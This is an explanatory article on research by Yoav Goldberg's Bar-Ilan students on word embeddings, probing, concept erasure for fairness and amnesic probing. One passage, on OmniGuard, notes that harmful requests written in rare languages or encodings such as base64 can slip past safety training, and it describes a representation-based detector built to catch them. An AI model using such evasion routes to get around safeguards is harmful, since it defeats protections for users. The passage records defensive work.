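# Yoav Goldberg's students and their influence on interpretability and fairness research

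## The researchers, their training and their early work

Yoav Goldberg is a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where he leads a research group in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The group is best known for its work on the internals of language models, which turn each word or sentence they process into a vector, a long list of numbers also called a representation. Goldberg and his students developed ways to remove a property such as gender from representations and to test whether the model relied on it. They also tried to define when an explanation of a model's output is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the output. One student designed a small programming language for describing what a transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, can compute. The group's work bears on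 interpretability, which studies how models reach their outputs, and on fairness research, which tries to keep attributes such as gender and race from affecting decisions that should not depend on them.

### The people

Goldberg came to these questions from syntax, having written his doctorate on the automatic parsing of Modern Hebrew at Ben-Gurion University under Michael Elhadad. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017), he worked at Google Research in New York from 2011 and joined Bar-Ilan in February 2013. His undated home page lists him as a professor at Bar-Ilan and research director of the Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for AI.

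Omer Levy finished his doctorate in 2016, the first of the students discussed here to do so. Goldberg and Ido Dagan, also of Bar-Ilan, jointly advised his thesis on word embeddings and their use in judging whether one text implies another. Levy then did a postdoc at the University of Washington before joining Facebook's AI research laboratory. He has been a senior lecturer at Tel Aviv University since 2020, according to the university's profile, *Dr. Omer Levy*. His main contribution at Bar-Ilan was a mathematical account of the word2vec program, and he later worked on the feed-forward layers of transformers.

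Gail Weiss earned a doctorate at the Technion under Eran Yahav and Goldberg. The Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* dates the thesis, *Neural Sequence Models: A Formal Lens*, to 2023. Weiss was then a postdoc in Antoine Bosselut's lab at EPFL in Switzerland, the last academic post listed on Weiss's own page. Weiss's main contribution is RASP, a programming language for transformers.

The other four, Hila Gonen, Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and Alon Jacovi, belonged to the Bar-Ilan group. Their public profiles tend to list the lab rather than a supervisor, but Goldberg is the last author, customarily the senior one, on each of the papers that made them known.

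In "Lipstick on a Pig" (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hid it. After postdocs at the University of Washington, Meta AI and Amazon, Gonen became an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia in August 2025, according to her own page. She has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair since 2026, according to the Canadian research organisation's profile of her. Her later research includes safety across languages, and she helped Verma, Hines and colleagues build a detector of harmful prompts (*OMNIGUARD*, 2025). In an interview with UBC Computer Science, Gonen said much of her work came from finding problems in existing models and then trying to fix them.

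Elazar led the work on amnesic probing, which erases a property from a model's representations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. After postdocs at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, he returned to Bar-Ilan University, where he is now an assistant professor. The university lists his subjects as interpretability, evaluation and data attribution. In his later research, he has studied how a model's behaviour depends on its training data.

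Ravfogel is the first author of INLP (iterative nullspace projection), a method that removes a concept by repeatedly training a classifier for it and deleting the direction the classifier used. In December 2024, Ravfogel announced finishing the doctorate and joining New York University's Center for Data Science as a faculty fellow. An October 2025 paper on why language models tend to separate true assertions from false ones linearly continues the same line of research.

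Jacovi wrote the group's 2020 paper on defining and evaluating faithfulness, with Goldberg as his only co-author. There is less evidence for his current job than for those of the other researchers. His speaker page on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, describes him as a research scientist at Google. His colleague Jonathan Herzig's Google Research profile lists papers from 2023 and 2024 with Jacovi as co-author but doesn't give Jacovi's job title.

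The researchers worked together on some of these ideas, so the ideas can't be assigned one to each person. Ravfogel's *Publications* page lists Elazar and Gonen as co-authors of INLP, and Ravfogel and Jacovi as co-authors of amnesic probing. Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zurich also co-authored several of the later papers on concept erasure.

### Vectors, directions and probes

Most of the group's work treats representations geometrically, so that a vector with 300 entries is a point in a 300-dimensional space. The simplest representation is a word embedding, one fixed vector per word, which a program learns from the words that appear around that word in text. "Bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Later models compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word, and that vector depends on the surrounding sentence.

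The basic operation on two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point roughly the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

A linear classifier makes a yes-or-no prediction from one dot product. It computes the score a · x + b for a representation x and outputs yes if the score is above zero. Training sets the weights a and the constant b. The weights form a vector, and in any number of dimensions, only movement along that vector's direction changes the score. For example, if a = (3, −1), adding (3, −1) to a representation raises its score by 10, while adding (1, 3), which is at right angles to a, does not change it. When researchers say that a model encodes gender as a direction, they mean roughly that a representation's position along some such direction predicts gender.

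A probe is a small classifier, linear or nonlinear, that researchers use to test what information a language model's representations (vectors) contain. To test for part of speech, for example, they leave the model unchanged, collect its vectors for many words whose part of speech they already know, and train the classifier to predict the part of speech from those vectors. If the classifier succeeds on words it was not trained on, the vectors carry that information, though the model may not use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much a property mattered to the model's task.

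### What word2vec computes

Before probing became a routine tool, Levy and Goldberg took up the more basic question of what quantity word2vec was optimising. The program, based on work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, produced very good word embeddings and was widely used by 2014, but nobody could answer that question exactly. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) answered it for the most popular version, skip-gram with negative sampling.

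That version works through a large body of text and pairs each word w with each nearby word c, its context. Every word has one vector for its role as a word and another for its role as a context. For each pair that occurs in the text, training pushes the dot product of the two vectors up. It also draws k contexts at random, the "negative samples", and pushes their dot products with w down. Write x for the dot product of w's vector and c's vector. Summed over the whole text, the part of the objective that concerns this one pair is

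#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · (#(w) · #(c) / |D|) · log σ(−x)

Here #(w,c) is the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) are the counts of the word and the context separately, |D| is the total number of pairs, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The first term favours a large x, in proportion to how often the pair really occurs. The second favours a small x, in proportion to how often chance alone would produce the pair, times k. The two forces balance where the derivative is zero, which happens when e^x equals #(w,c) · |D| / (k · #(w) · #(c)). Taking logarithms gives the result:

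x = PMI(w,c) − log k

PMI(w,c) is the pointwise mutual information of w and c, the logarithm of P(w,c) / (P(w) · P(c)). It measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if independent. The other term, log k, is a constant shift that depends only on the number of negative samples.

Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 contain the word and 2,000 contain the context. We would expect the two to occur together twice by chance. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 3.0 (natural logarithm). With k = 5, the shift is about 1.6, so the best dot product is about 1.4.

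The shifted PMI values can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Word2vec implicitly factorises this table. It approximates the table as the product of two much narrower ones, which hold the word vectors and the context vectors, without ever building the table itself. Researchers had used PMI tables to measure word similarity for many years, so the result connected a popular neural method to a familiar statistic. A referee in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews called it "an important result" and noted the long use of PMI tables.

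The derivation assumes that every dot product can take its own best value, which requires vectors with very many dimensions. Real embeddings have a few hundred, while the table in Levy and Goldberg's experiments, built from 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, had 189,533 rows and as many columns. Word2vec therefore cannot fit every pair exactly, and its objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than on rare ones. With k = 1, the objective value it reached fell short of the theoretical optimum by 31.4 per cent at 100 dimensions and by 7.4 per cent at 1,000.

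Getting closer to the optimum did not reliably produce better vectors, either. Levy and Goldberg also tried using the rows of the shifted table directly, with negative cells set to zero, which came within a tiny fraction of one per cent of the optimum. On WordSim353, a standard test of word similarity, the table's correlation with human ratings was 0.687 at best, against 0.666 for word2vec, and they called the methods roughly equal. But on grammatical analogies ("good is to best as smart is to smartest"), word2vec answered 62.7 per cent correctly and the table 46.6 per cent. They conjectured that word2vec benefits here from giving extra weight to frequent pairs, because grammar depends on common words such as "the" and "had". So some of the usefulness of word2vec's vectors comes from the way they depart from the optimum.

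Even so, the result made word vectors much less mysterious by showing that they are compressed records of which words occur near each other. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than expected by chance, the optimal dot product between their vectors increases, regardless of whether people approve of the association.

### A parser without hand-made features

Word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Goldberg's next influential result came from his earlier subject, parsing, and used vectors that depend on the sentence. A dependency parser finds, for each word, the word it depends on. In "the brown fox jumped", both "the" and "brown" depend on "fox", and "fox" depends on "jumped". Parser designers had long put much of their effort into choosing features, the clues a program uses to score a possible analysis. A typical feature combined a word with another word already attached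 to it, and one well-regarded set contained 72 templates for such combinations. With neural networks, people no longer had to design the combinations, but they still had to choose the inputs, and a leading neural parser of 2014 used 18 of them.

Eliyahu Kiperwasser, who was also at Bar-Ilan, and Goldberg replaced nearly all of this with learned vectors in *Simple and Accurate Dependency Parsing Using Bidirectional LSTM Feature Representations* (2016). They used a bidirectional LSTM, which is a pair of recurrent networks. One processes the sentence from the beginning up to a given word, the other from the end back to that word, and each produces a vector that summarises what it has processed. Joined together, the two vectors represent the word and its whole context. The networks start from embeddings of each word and its part of speech, and they train together with the parser, so the parser's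 mistakes adjust the vectors.

Kiperwasser and Goldberg built two parsers on this base. The first scores every possible link between two words from just two vectors, one for each word, and then searches for the tree with the highest total score. The second builds the tree step by step. It keeps partly processed words on a stack and the remaining words in a queue, and it chooses each step using the vectors of the top three words on the stack and the first word in the queue.

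On a standard English test set, both parsers attached 93.1 per cent of words correctly. They matched a far more elaborate parser with a large hand-designed feature set, and beat the best comparable neural system, which reached 92.7. On Chinese, the two-vector parser scored 86.6 per cent, against 86.1 for that neural system. With word embeddings from outside data and eleven vectors instead of four, the step-by-step parser rose to 93.9 on English, just below the best competitor's 94.0. The parsers' main advantage was their simplicity, and their accuracy matched or nearly matched that of the best parsers of the time.

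The step-by-step parser with four vectors did not use the part of the tree it had already built, although earlier parsers of its type had relied heavily on that information. Kiperwasser and Goldberg took the parser's accuracy as a sign that the vectors allowed it to estimate much of what was missing. That is a reasonable guess, but parsing accuracy alone cannot confirm it. Nobody had designed the vectors to contain any particular fact about grammar, and finding out what they did contain required a different kind of experiment.

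### From parsing to probing

Goldberg had already co-authored papers on such experiments. His CV lists a 2016 paper with Tal Linzen and Emmanuel Dupoux on whether LSTMs learn syntax-sensitive dependencies, and a 2017 paper, with Yossi Adi as first author, that examined sentence embeddings by training classifiers to predict simple properties from them, a method now called probing.

OmniGuard later applied the technique to detecting harmful prompts. Safety training works best in English and other well-resourced languages, so a harmful request in a rarer language, or in a code such as base64, can get past it. Verma led the project at the University of Washington with colleagues there, including Gonen, and at Microsoft. The method first finds the layer of a language model where a sentence and its translation have the most similar representations, compared with pairs of unrelated sentences. In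 Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, this was layer 57. A small neural network then learns to predict from that layer's vectors whether a prompt is harmful, without any change to the language model itself.

Verma and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,800 English examples and their translations, using only half of their 73 languages. Average accuracy was 86.2 per cent over 53 natural languages and 73.1 per cent over 20 artificial codes. Versions for other models reached 88.3 per cent on images and 93.1 per cent on speech. On six benchmarks written in several languages, OmniGuard averaged 86.4 per cent and had the best score on three. PolyGuard, the strongest competitor, averaged 83.2 per cent with far more training data. OmniGuard's check takes little extra computation because it uses vectors the model has already produced while processing the prompt, and it ran about 120 times faster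 than the next fastest method.

A filter of this kind needs only vectors in which harmful and harmless prompts can be distinguished. It can work even if the language model doesn't use the distinction, so its success is not evidence about how the model reaches its answers. The weaker result on codes fits the finding that the model's representations of coded text and of its English original were much less alike. The operator also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so outsiders can use the method only on open models.

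## Removing gender, race and other attributes from representations

If a small classifier can predict a person's race or gender from a model's vectors, a system that makes decisions from those vectors can use race or gender too, even if nobody intended it. By 2018, researchers had proposed several ways to remove these protected attributes from the vectors. Two papers from the Bar-Ilan group showed that popular methods removed much less than they appeared to.

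### Two negative results

In adversarial training, an encoder turns a text into a vector, and a classifier uses the vector for the main task. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute from the same vector. Training adjusts the encoder to help the main classifier and hinder the adversary. Once the adversary predicts no better than chance, the attribute seems to have been removed from the vector.

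Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this by training a new classifier, the attacker, after the encoder's training had ended. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets, but the encoder could no longer adapt to it. The main task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Their race labels were proxies, inferred in an earlier project from users' locations and wording.

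| Main task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy stayed close to 50 per cent throughout, so it was a poor gauge of how much information about the attribute remained. One possible explanation was that the encoder had overfitted, learning to hide the attribute only in its training tweets. Elazar and Goldberg ruled this out by training and testing attackers on those tweets alone, holding out a tenth for the test. Overfitting would have left the attackers near 50 per cent, but they reached between 58.1 and 64.3. In a separate check, the attacker on the sentiment task reached 59.7 per cent on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Using five adversaries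 at once lowered the 56.0 per cent to 54.8, and with ten the main task would no longer train. Rare words may be part of the reason the attribute was hard to remove. Tweets that nearly every attacker classified correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and training gives an encoder few chances to adjust the vector of a rare word.

Researchers used different methods to reduce gender bias in word embeddings. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its dot product with the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Their method set the word's component along a gender direction to zero unless the word was gendered by definition, like "mother". Jieyu Zhao and colleagues later trained new embeddings that concentrated gender information in a single coordinate, which users could drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias by the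 he-minus-she measure.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined how the supposedly neutral words were positioned relative to one another. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words by the original measure and sorted their vectors into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings with 92.5 per cent accuracy for Bolukbasi's embeddings and 85.6 per cent for Zhao's. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9 and 96.5 per cent accuracy, respectively.

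Changing word vectors along one direction barely changes most of the distances between them. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg argued that discrimination is more likely to arise through associations like these. For example, a program that screens CVs could learn to favour stereotypically male words without using "he" or "she". They did not test such a program, so the harm is an inference, but their results refute the claim that debiasing had removed the gender information.

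### INLP: removing one direction at a time

The Bolukbasi method removed a direction exactly, but people had to choose it. Adversarial training learned from data what to remove, but did so unreliably. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, combined the strengths of the two. Their goal was linear guardedness, which they defined by accuracy: no linear classifier should predict the attribute better than someone who always guesses the most common value. For an attribute with two values, INLP works as follows:

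1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, and scale its weights to a vector w of length 1.
2. Form the matrix P = I − ww^T, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying x by P subtracts the part of x that lies along w.
3. Replace every representation x with Px.
4. Train a new classifier on the results and repeat, until a new classifier can do no better than the guess.

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the classifier's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w from x gives (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The same procedure gives every x a score of 0, so this classifier becomes useless. Other classifiers may still work because many directions correlate with gender to some degree, so the method needs more than one round. Each round removes one dimension. Each new w is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds do not undo earlier ones.

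Before INLP was applied to word embeddings, a linear classifier could distinguish male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100 per cent accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent. Removing learned directions worked better than removing directions chosen by people. Ten rounds of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as "father" minus "mother", left it at 80.7 per cent.

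A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, but the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. Whether an embedding passes the test therefore depends on the classifier used. Much of the neighbour effect also remained, as the correlation between a profession's original bias and the leanings of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

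Ravfogel and colleagues also tried INLP on predicting people's professions from 393,423 short online biographies. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For surgeons, this is the difference between the share of female surgeons and the share of male surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. With vectors from BERT, a widely used language model, INLP roughly halved the gap, from 0.184 to 0.095 (the root mean square over 28 professions). But it also removed information that helped predict professions. INLP used 300 classifiers on vectors with 768 entries, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

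The loss in accuracy also depended on how closely the task and the attribute were related. In an experiment on tweets, INLP barely changed sentiment accuracy when both dialect groups were equally common among happy and sad tweets. When one group wrote 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones, INLP reduced the gap between the groups from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

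### RLACE and LEACE: removing less

INLP deletes the direction that the current classifier finds most useful, which need not be the direction whose loss would hurt every later classifier most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, stated the second aim directly as a game:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ predicts the concept from Px

The predictor θ minimizes the loss, while the eraser maximizes it with a projection P that removes at most k dimensions, a number fixed in advance. Ravfogel and colleagues solved this game exactly for linear regression, where the eraser needs to remove only one direction, the covariance between the representations and the concept. INLP would first remove the regression's weight vector, which generally points in a different direction, so it can remove more dimensions than necessary.

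They found no such formula for classification. The average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, so the set of allowed choices is not convex and standard methods can get stuck. Their method, RLACE, also allows all such averages, and this larger set is called the Fantope. RLACE alternates between small improvements to the predictor and the eraser, and moves the eraser back into the Fantope after each step.

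Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this search with a formula. They defined linear guardedness by loss instead of accuracy, requiring that no linear predictor achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction for any convex loss function, such as the one used in logistic regression. They proved that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean representation.

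One half of the proof uses the fact that, with a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at the class's mean. If all the class means are equal, the predictor can therefore do no better than a constant equal to its output at that shared mean. Conversely, if the means differ, giving a constant predictor a small slope in the direction of the difference lowers the logistic loss.

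To erase a concept, then, it is enough to make the class means equal. Many edits do that, and LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Q Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

μ is the mean of all the representations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how their coordinates vary together. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) "whitens" the data, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Q keeps only the part of the whitened data that lies along the directions in which the class means differ. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) returns that part to the original scale, and the formula subtracts it.

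A two-dimensional example shows why whitening helps. Suppose the overall mean is zero and the class means differ only in the first coordinate. The coordinates have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 1. A perpendicular projection sets the first coordinate to zero, turning (3, 2) into (0, 2). LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. Here that prediction equals the second coordinate, so (3, 2) becomes (2, 2). Both edits make the class means equal, but the average squared change is 2 for the projection and 1 for LEACE. Whitening accounts for the correlation between the coordinates, so LEACE keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted linearly from the second.

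In a test on BERT's vectors for the biographies, LEACE reduced linear gender prediction to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close to this result and INLP did not, but LEACE was about 100 times faster than RLACE. Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to erase part of speech from every layer of several language models.

The lead author worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit known for open language models and for research on interpretability and alignment. Ravfogel was a co-author. The paper takes its notion of guardedness from his earlier work and reuses the biographies test, so it documents the Bar-Ilan group's influence on alignment-adjacent research.

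### Does erasure make decisions fair?

LEACE had mixed results on fairness in the biographies test. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose again to 0.158, while accuracy improved by less than one point. Gender still could not be predicted linearly from the edited vectors across the whole dataset, because their averages for men and women were equal. But the gap compares men and women within each profession, where the averages could still differ.

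Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that, after INLP, a dataset can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains predictable among nurses alone. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that the two aims conflict. Write W for the task label and Z for the attribute, both 0 or 1. Suppose that, among people with the same W, a linear score has the same average whatever their Z. Its average is then some number m₁ when W = 1 and m₀ when W = 0, and the averages of the two Z groups differ by

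[P(W=1 | Z=1) − P(W=1 | Z=0)] × (m₁ − m₀)

Overall guardedness requires this product to be zero. If the task and the attribute are associated, the first factor is not zero, so m₁ must equal m₀ and the score has no linear signal about the task. So in that case, a score cannot combine overall guardedness, guardedness within each task label and a linear task signal.

For example, a representation could be a single number, e = 2W − Z, where W is the task label and Z is the attribute. If W is 1 for 75 per cent of people with Z = 1 and for 25 per cent of people with Z = 0, the average of e is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5 in the first group and 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 in the second. Because these averages are equal, LEACE would leave e unchanged. But among people with W = 1, e is 1 if Z is 1 and 2 if Z is 0. Among people with W = 0, e is −1 if Z is 1 and 0 if Z is 0, so anyone who knows W can determine Z exactly from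 e.

The example also shows that the two definitions of guardedness differ. A rule that predicts Z = 0 when e is above 1.5 and Z = 1 otherwise is right about everyone with Z = 1 and about a quarter of those with Z = 0, so it is 62.5 per cent accurate if the groups are equal in size. Equal means rule out a lower convex loss, but not better accuracy. A logistic regression fitted to these data would give everyone the same score and so miss the leak. Similarly, as He and colleagues point out, a linear probe at chance on the data used to fit LEACE is no evidence of safety, because the formula forces that result.

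Their experiments used images, although the proof applies to vectors of any kind. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes and four vision models, attackers could still infer the erased attribute among images with the same task label after LEACE was applied. A second dataset consisted of chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which is a sign of earlier treatment. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without one.

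He and colleagues also adapted LEACE to equalise the means within each task label instead of overall. On the X-rays, this version recovered most of the task performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and its leakage within labels stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. By design, it does not guarantee overall guardedness. Which version is fairer depends on whether the goal is equal average scores for the two groups or equal treatment of people with the same true label.

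### Nonlinear erasure in 2026

All these guarantees apply only to linear predictors, and the network that recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy after INLP was nonlinear. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to go further in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* by applying the RLACE game after a nonlinear transformation of the vectors, but this protects only against predictors that are linear after that same transformation. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless one knew in detail how the data arose.

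Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, targeted the statistical dependence between the representation and the attribute. They measured it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which sums how strongly smooth functions of the two can covary. With a suitable choice of functions, the criterion is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to lower their output's dependence on the attribute while keeping its dependence high on the original representation and, if available, the task labels. Between encoders, it rearranges the features to make the remaining task information easier to preserve.

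Obliviator reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to about chance on biographies and tweets, where the best earlier methods had left it 8 to 14 points higher. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) report how well profession could still be predicted after Obliviator erased gender from BERT's biography vectors. When gender accuracy was about 56 per cent, roughly chance, profession accuracy was also about 56 per cent, or 61 if Obliviator had access to the profession labels. Profession classifiers reach around 80 per cent on the unedited vectors.

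Some of that loss was avoidable. Simai and colleagues trained an encoder to produce output that was independent of gender but still let a decoder reconstruct the original vector when it was also given the gender label. Professions could then be predicted with about 74 per cent accuracy at the same level of leakage. The loss also varies with the language model. Akbari and colleagues found only a mild loss on vectors from a larger model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B, when they used the profession labels. Simai and colleagues proved a guarantee for their approach, but it assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept being removed, and profession is not independent of gender. They also warn that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

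Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) designed *MANCE*, the newest method from Bar-Ilan, on the assumption that the vectors a model produces from real inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. If so, an edit that moves a vector off the surface is more likely to damage other information. The method trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and finds the direction in which each vector would have to move to change the probe's output. It estimates the surface around the vector from its nearest unedited neighbours and keeps only the part of the move that runs along the surface. Each step is limited to a set fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. The method repeats this process for many rounds, training a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then removes the largest differences in covariance between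 the classes.

They tested it in 119 settings. Thirty-nine paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts: gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 came from 40 facial attributes, each tested with two sets of other attributes to preserve. Following Elazar and Goldberg, they measured leakage with a newly trained nonlinear classifier. They compared methods under fixed limits on how much accuracy could fall on the information to be kept.

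MANCE++ stayed within a limit of three percentage points in 37 of 39 text settings, and in those 37 it left an average leakage of 0.0 points above the majority guess. Across all 39, LEACE left 18.6 points and INLP 13.8. The constraint to the surface appears to matter, because a version without it left 9.8 points and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings. Gender, which is closely tied to profession, was the hardest concept to remove. With a five-point limit, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of 13 models and Obliviator on none.

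The comparison with Obliviator is less secure than the others. One of the paper's tables shows Obliviator staying within the three-point limit in 13 of the 39 text settings, but another shows it doing so in all 39. MANCE also takes about eight minutes on a fast processor, while LEACE takes seconds, and it has no proof. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that the results hold for one type of probe and for the information they chose to preserve, so a different classifier might still recover the concept.

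## Testing what a model uses and whether an explanation is faithful

Erasure also gave the Bar-Ilan group a way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. If erasing a property changes the model's output, that strengthens the case that the model was using it.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this test amnesic probing and applied it to BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words. They took BERT's final vector for each word, used INLP to remove the directions that predicted a property, and had BERT predict the word from what remained. Removing any directions from a vector can make BERT's predictions worse, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy was about 94 per cent before any directions were removed.

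| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After erasing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00% | 738 | 94.12% | 12.31% | 7.05% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50% | 585 | 94.12% | 56.47% | 12.31% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34% | 264 | 94.12% | 89.65% | 61.92% |
| Named entity type | 93.53% | 133 | 94.00% | 92.56% | 83.14% |
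| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 36 | 94.00% | 93.75% | 94.21% |
| End of a phrase | 83.09% | 22 | 94.00% | 93.86% | 94.32% |

Coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) is the clearest example of information that BERT uses. Erasing it lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. A probe detected phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet BERT did slightly better without them. Probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across these six properties (a coefficient of 0.09), but six are too few to establish much.

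The phrase result applies only to the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT might use phrase boundaries earlier. Another experiment gives this some support. When they hid the word from BERT, erasing phrase ends from the final vector lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions, and erasing phrase ends from layer 6 lowered it the most.

The errors were also consistent with what had been erased. With the word hidden, erasing part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT often put a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged, such as "rotate" for "and".

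The dependency result is much weaker. INLP removed 738 of the vector's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much. Elazar and colleagues still concluded that BERT needs dependency information. But with the word hidden, accuracy fell to 4.67 per cent after either removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the information.

They also checked whether INLP had removed more than the target property. They gave BERT the correct label alongside the edited vector, retrained the output layer and measured how much accuracy recovered. For coarse part of speech, it reached 97 per cent. Adding the label to unedited vectors raised their accuracy by three to four points, so 97 per cent was close to a full recovery. For dependency labels, accuracy reached only 74 per cent, so INLP had removed other useful information too.

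### What else erasure removes

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, criticised the training of the probe, on which all this depends. They proved that a probe may use features that merely correlate with a concept, even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy. This is because the training they analysed maximises the gap between two classes, and a correlated feature can widen that gap.

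Suppose a vector has one coordinate for profession and one for gender, and a classifier labels people surgeons if the first coordinate is positive and nurses otherwise. An ideal gender probe would use the direction (0, 1), but if most of the surgeons are men, training might produce (0.6, 0.8) instead. Removing that direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1, −2) into (1.6, −1.2). The classifier labelled both people surgeons before the edit, but now it labels the first a nurse. The two vectors originally differed only in gender, so removing the probe's direction has made a fair classifier depend on gender.

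Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. INLP should therefore not have changed their accuracy. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Whenever contradiction and negation words were correlated in the data given to INLP, accuracy eventually fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier had been using negation.

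Ravfogel accepted in a comment on the LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* that such cases exist and that the methods rely on correlation. He noted that the group had already acknowledged this, and maintained that the methods work in practice. The paper on amnesic probing does warn against causal readings for this reason. For coarse part of speech, the near-full recovery also partly answers the objection, since supplying the label should not repair damage to unrelated features. The random control doesn't help here, because random directions have no particular tendency to correlate with the property.

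A smaller edit is less open to the objection. LEACE erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT by removing 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still partly predict the tags. Belrose and colleagues reran amnesic probing with LEACE, editing one layer at a time. They found little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas with INLP the largest effect was at layer 6. So where BERT appears to use part of speech depends on the erasure method.

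They then erased part of speech from every layer of a model, which they called concept scrubbing. Editing one layer changes the vectors in all later ones, so they fitted LEACE to each layer in turn, using the vectors produced by the edited layers before it. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Erasing part of speech raised the error of Meta's LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. For EleutherAI's Pythia 12B, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 for random directions.

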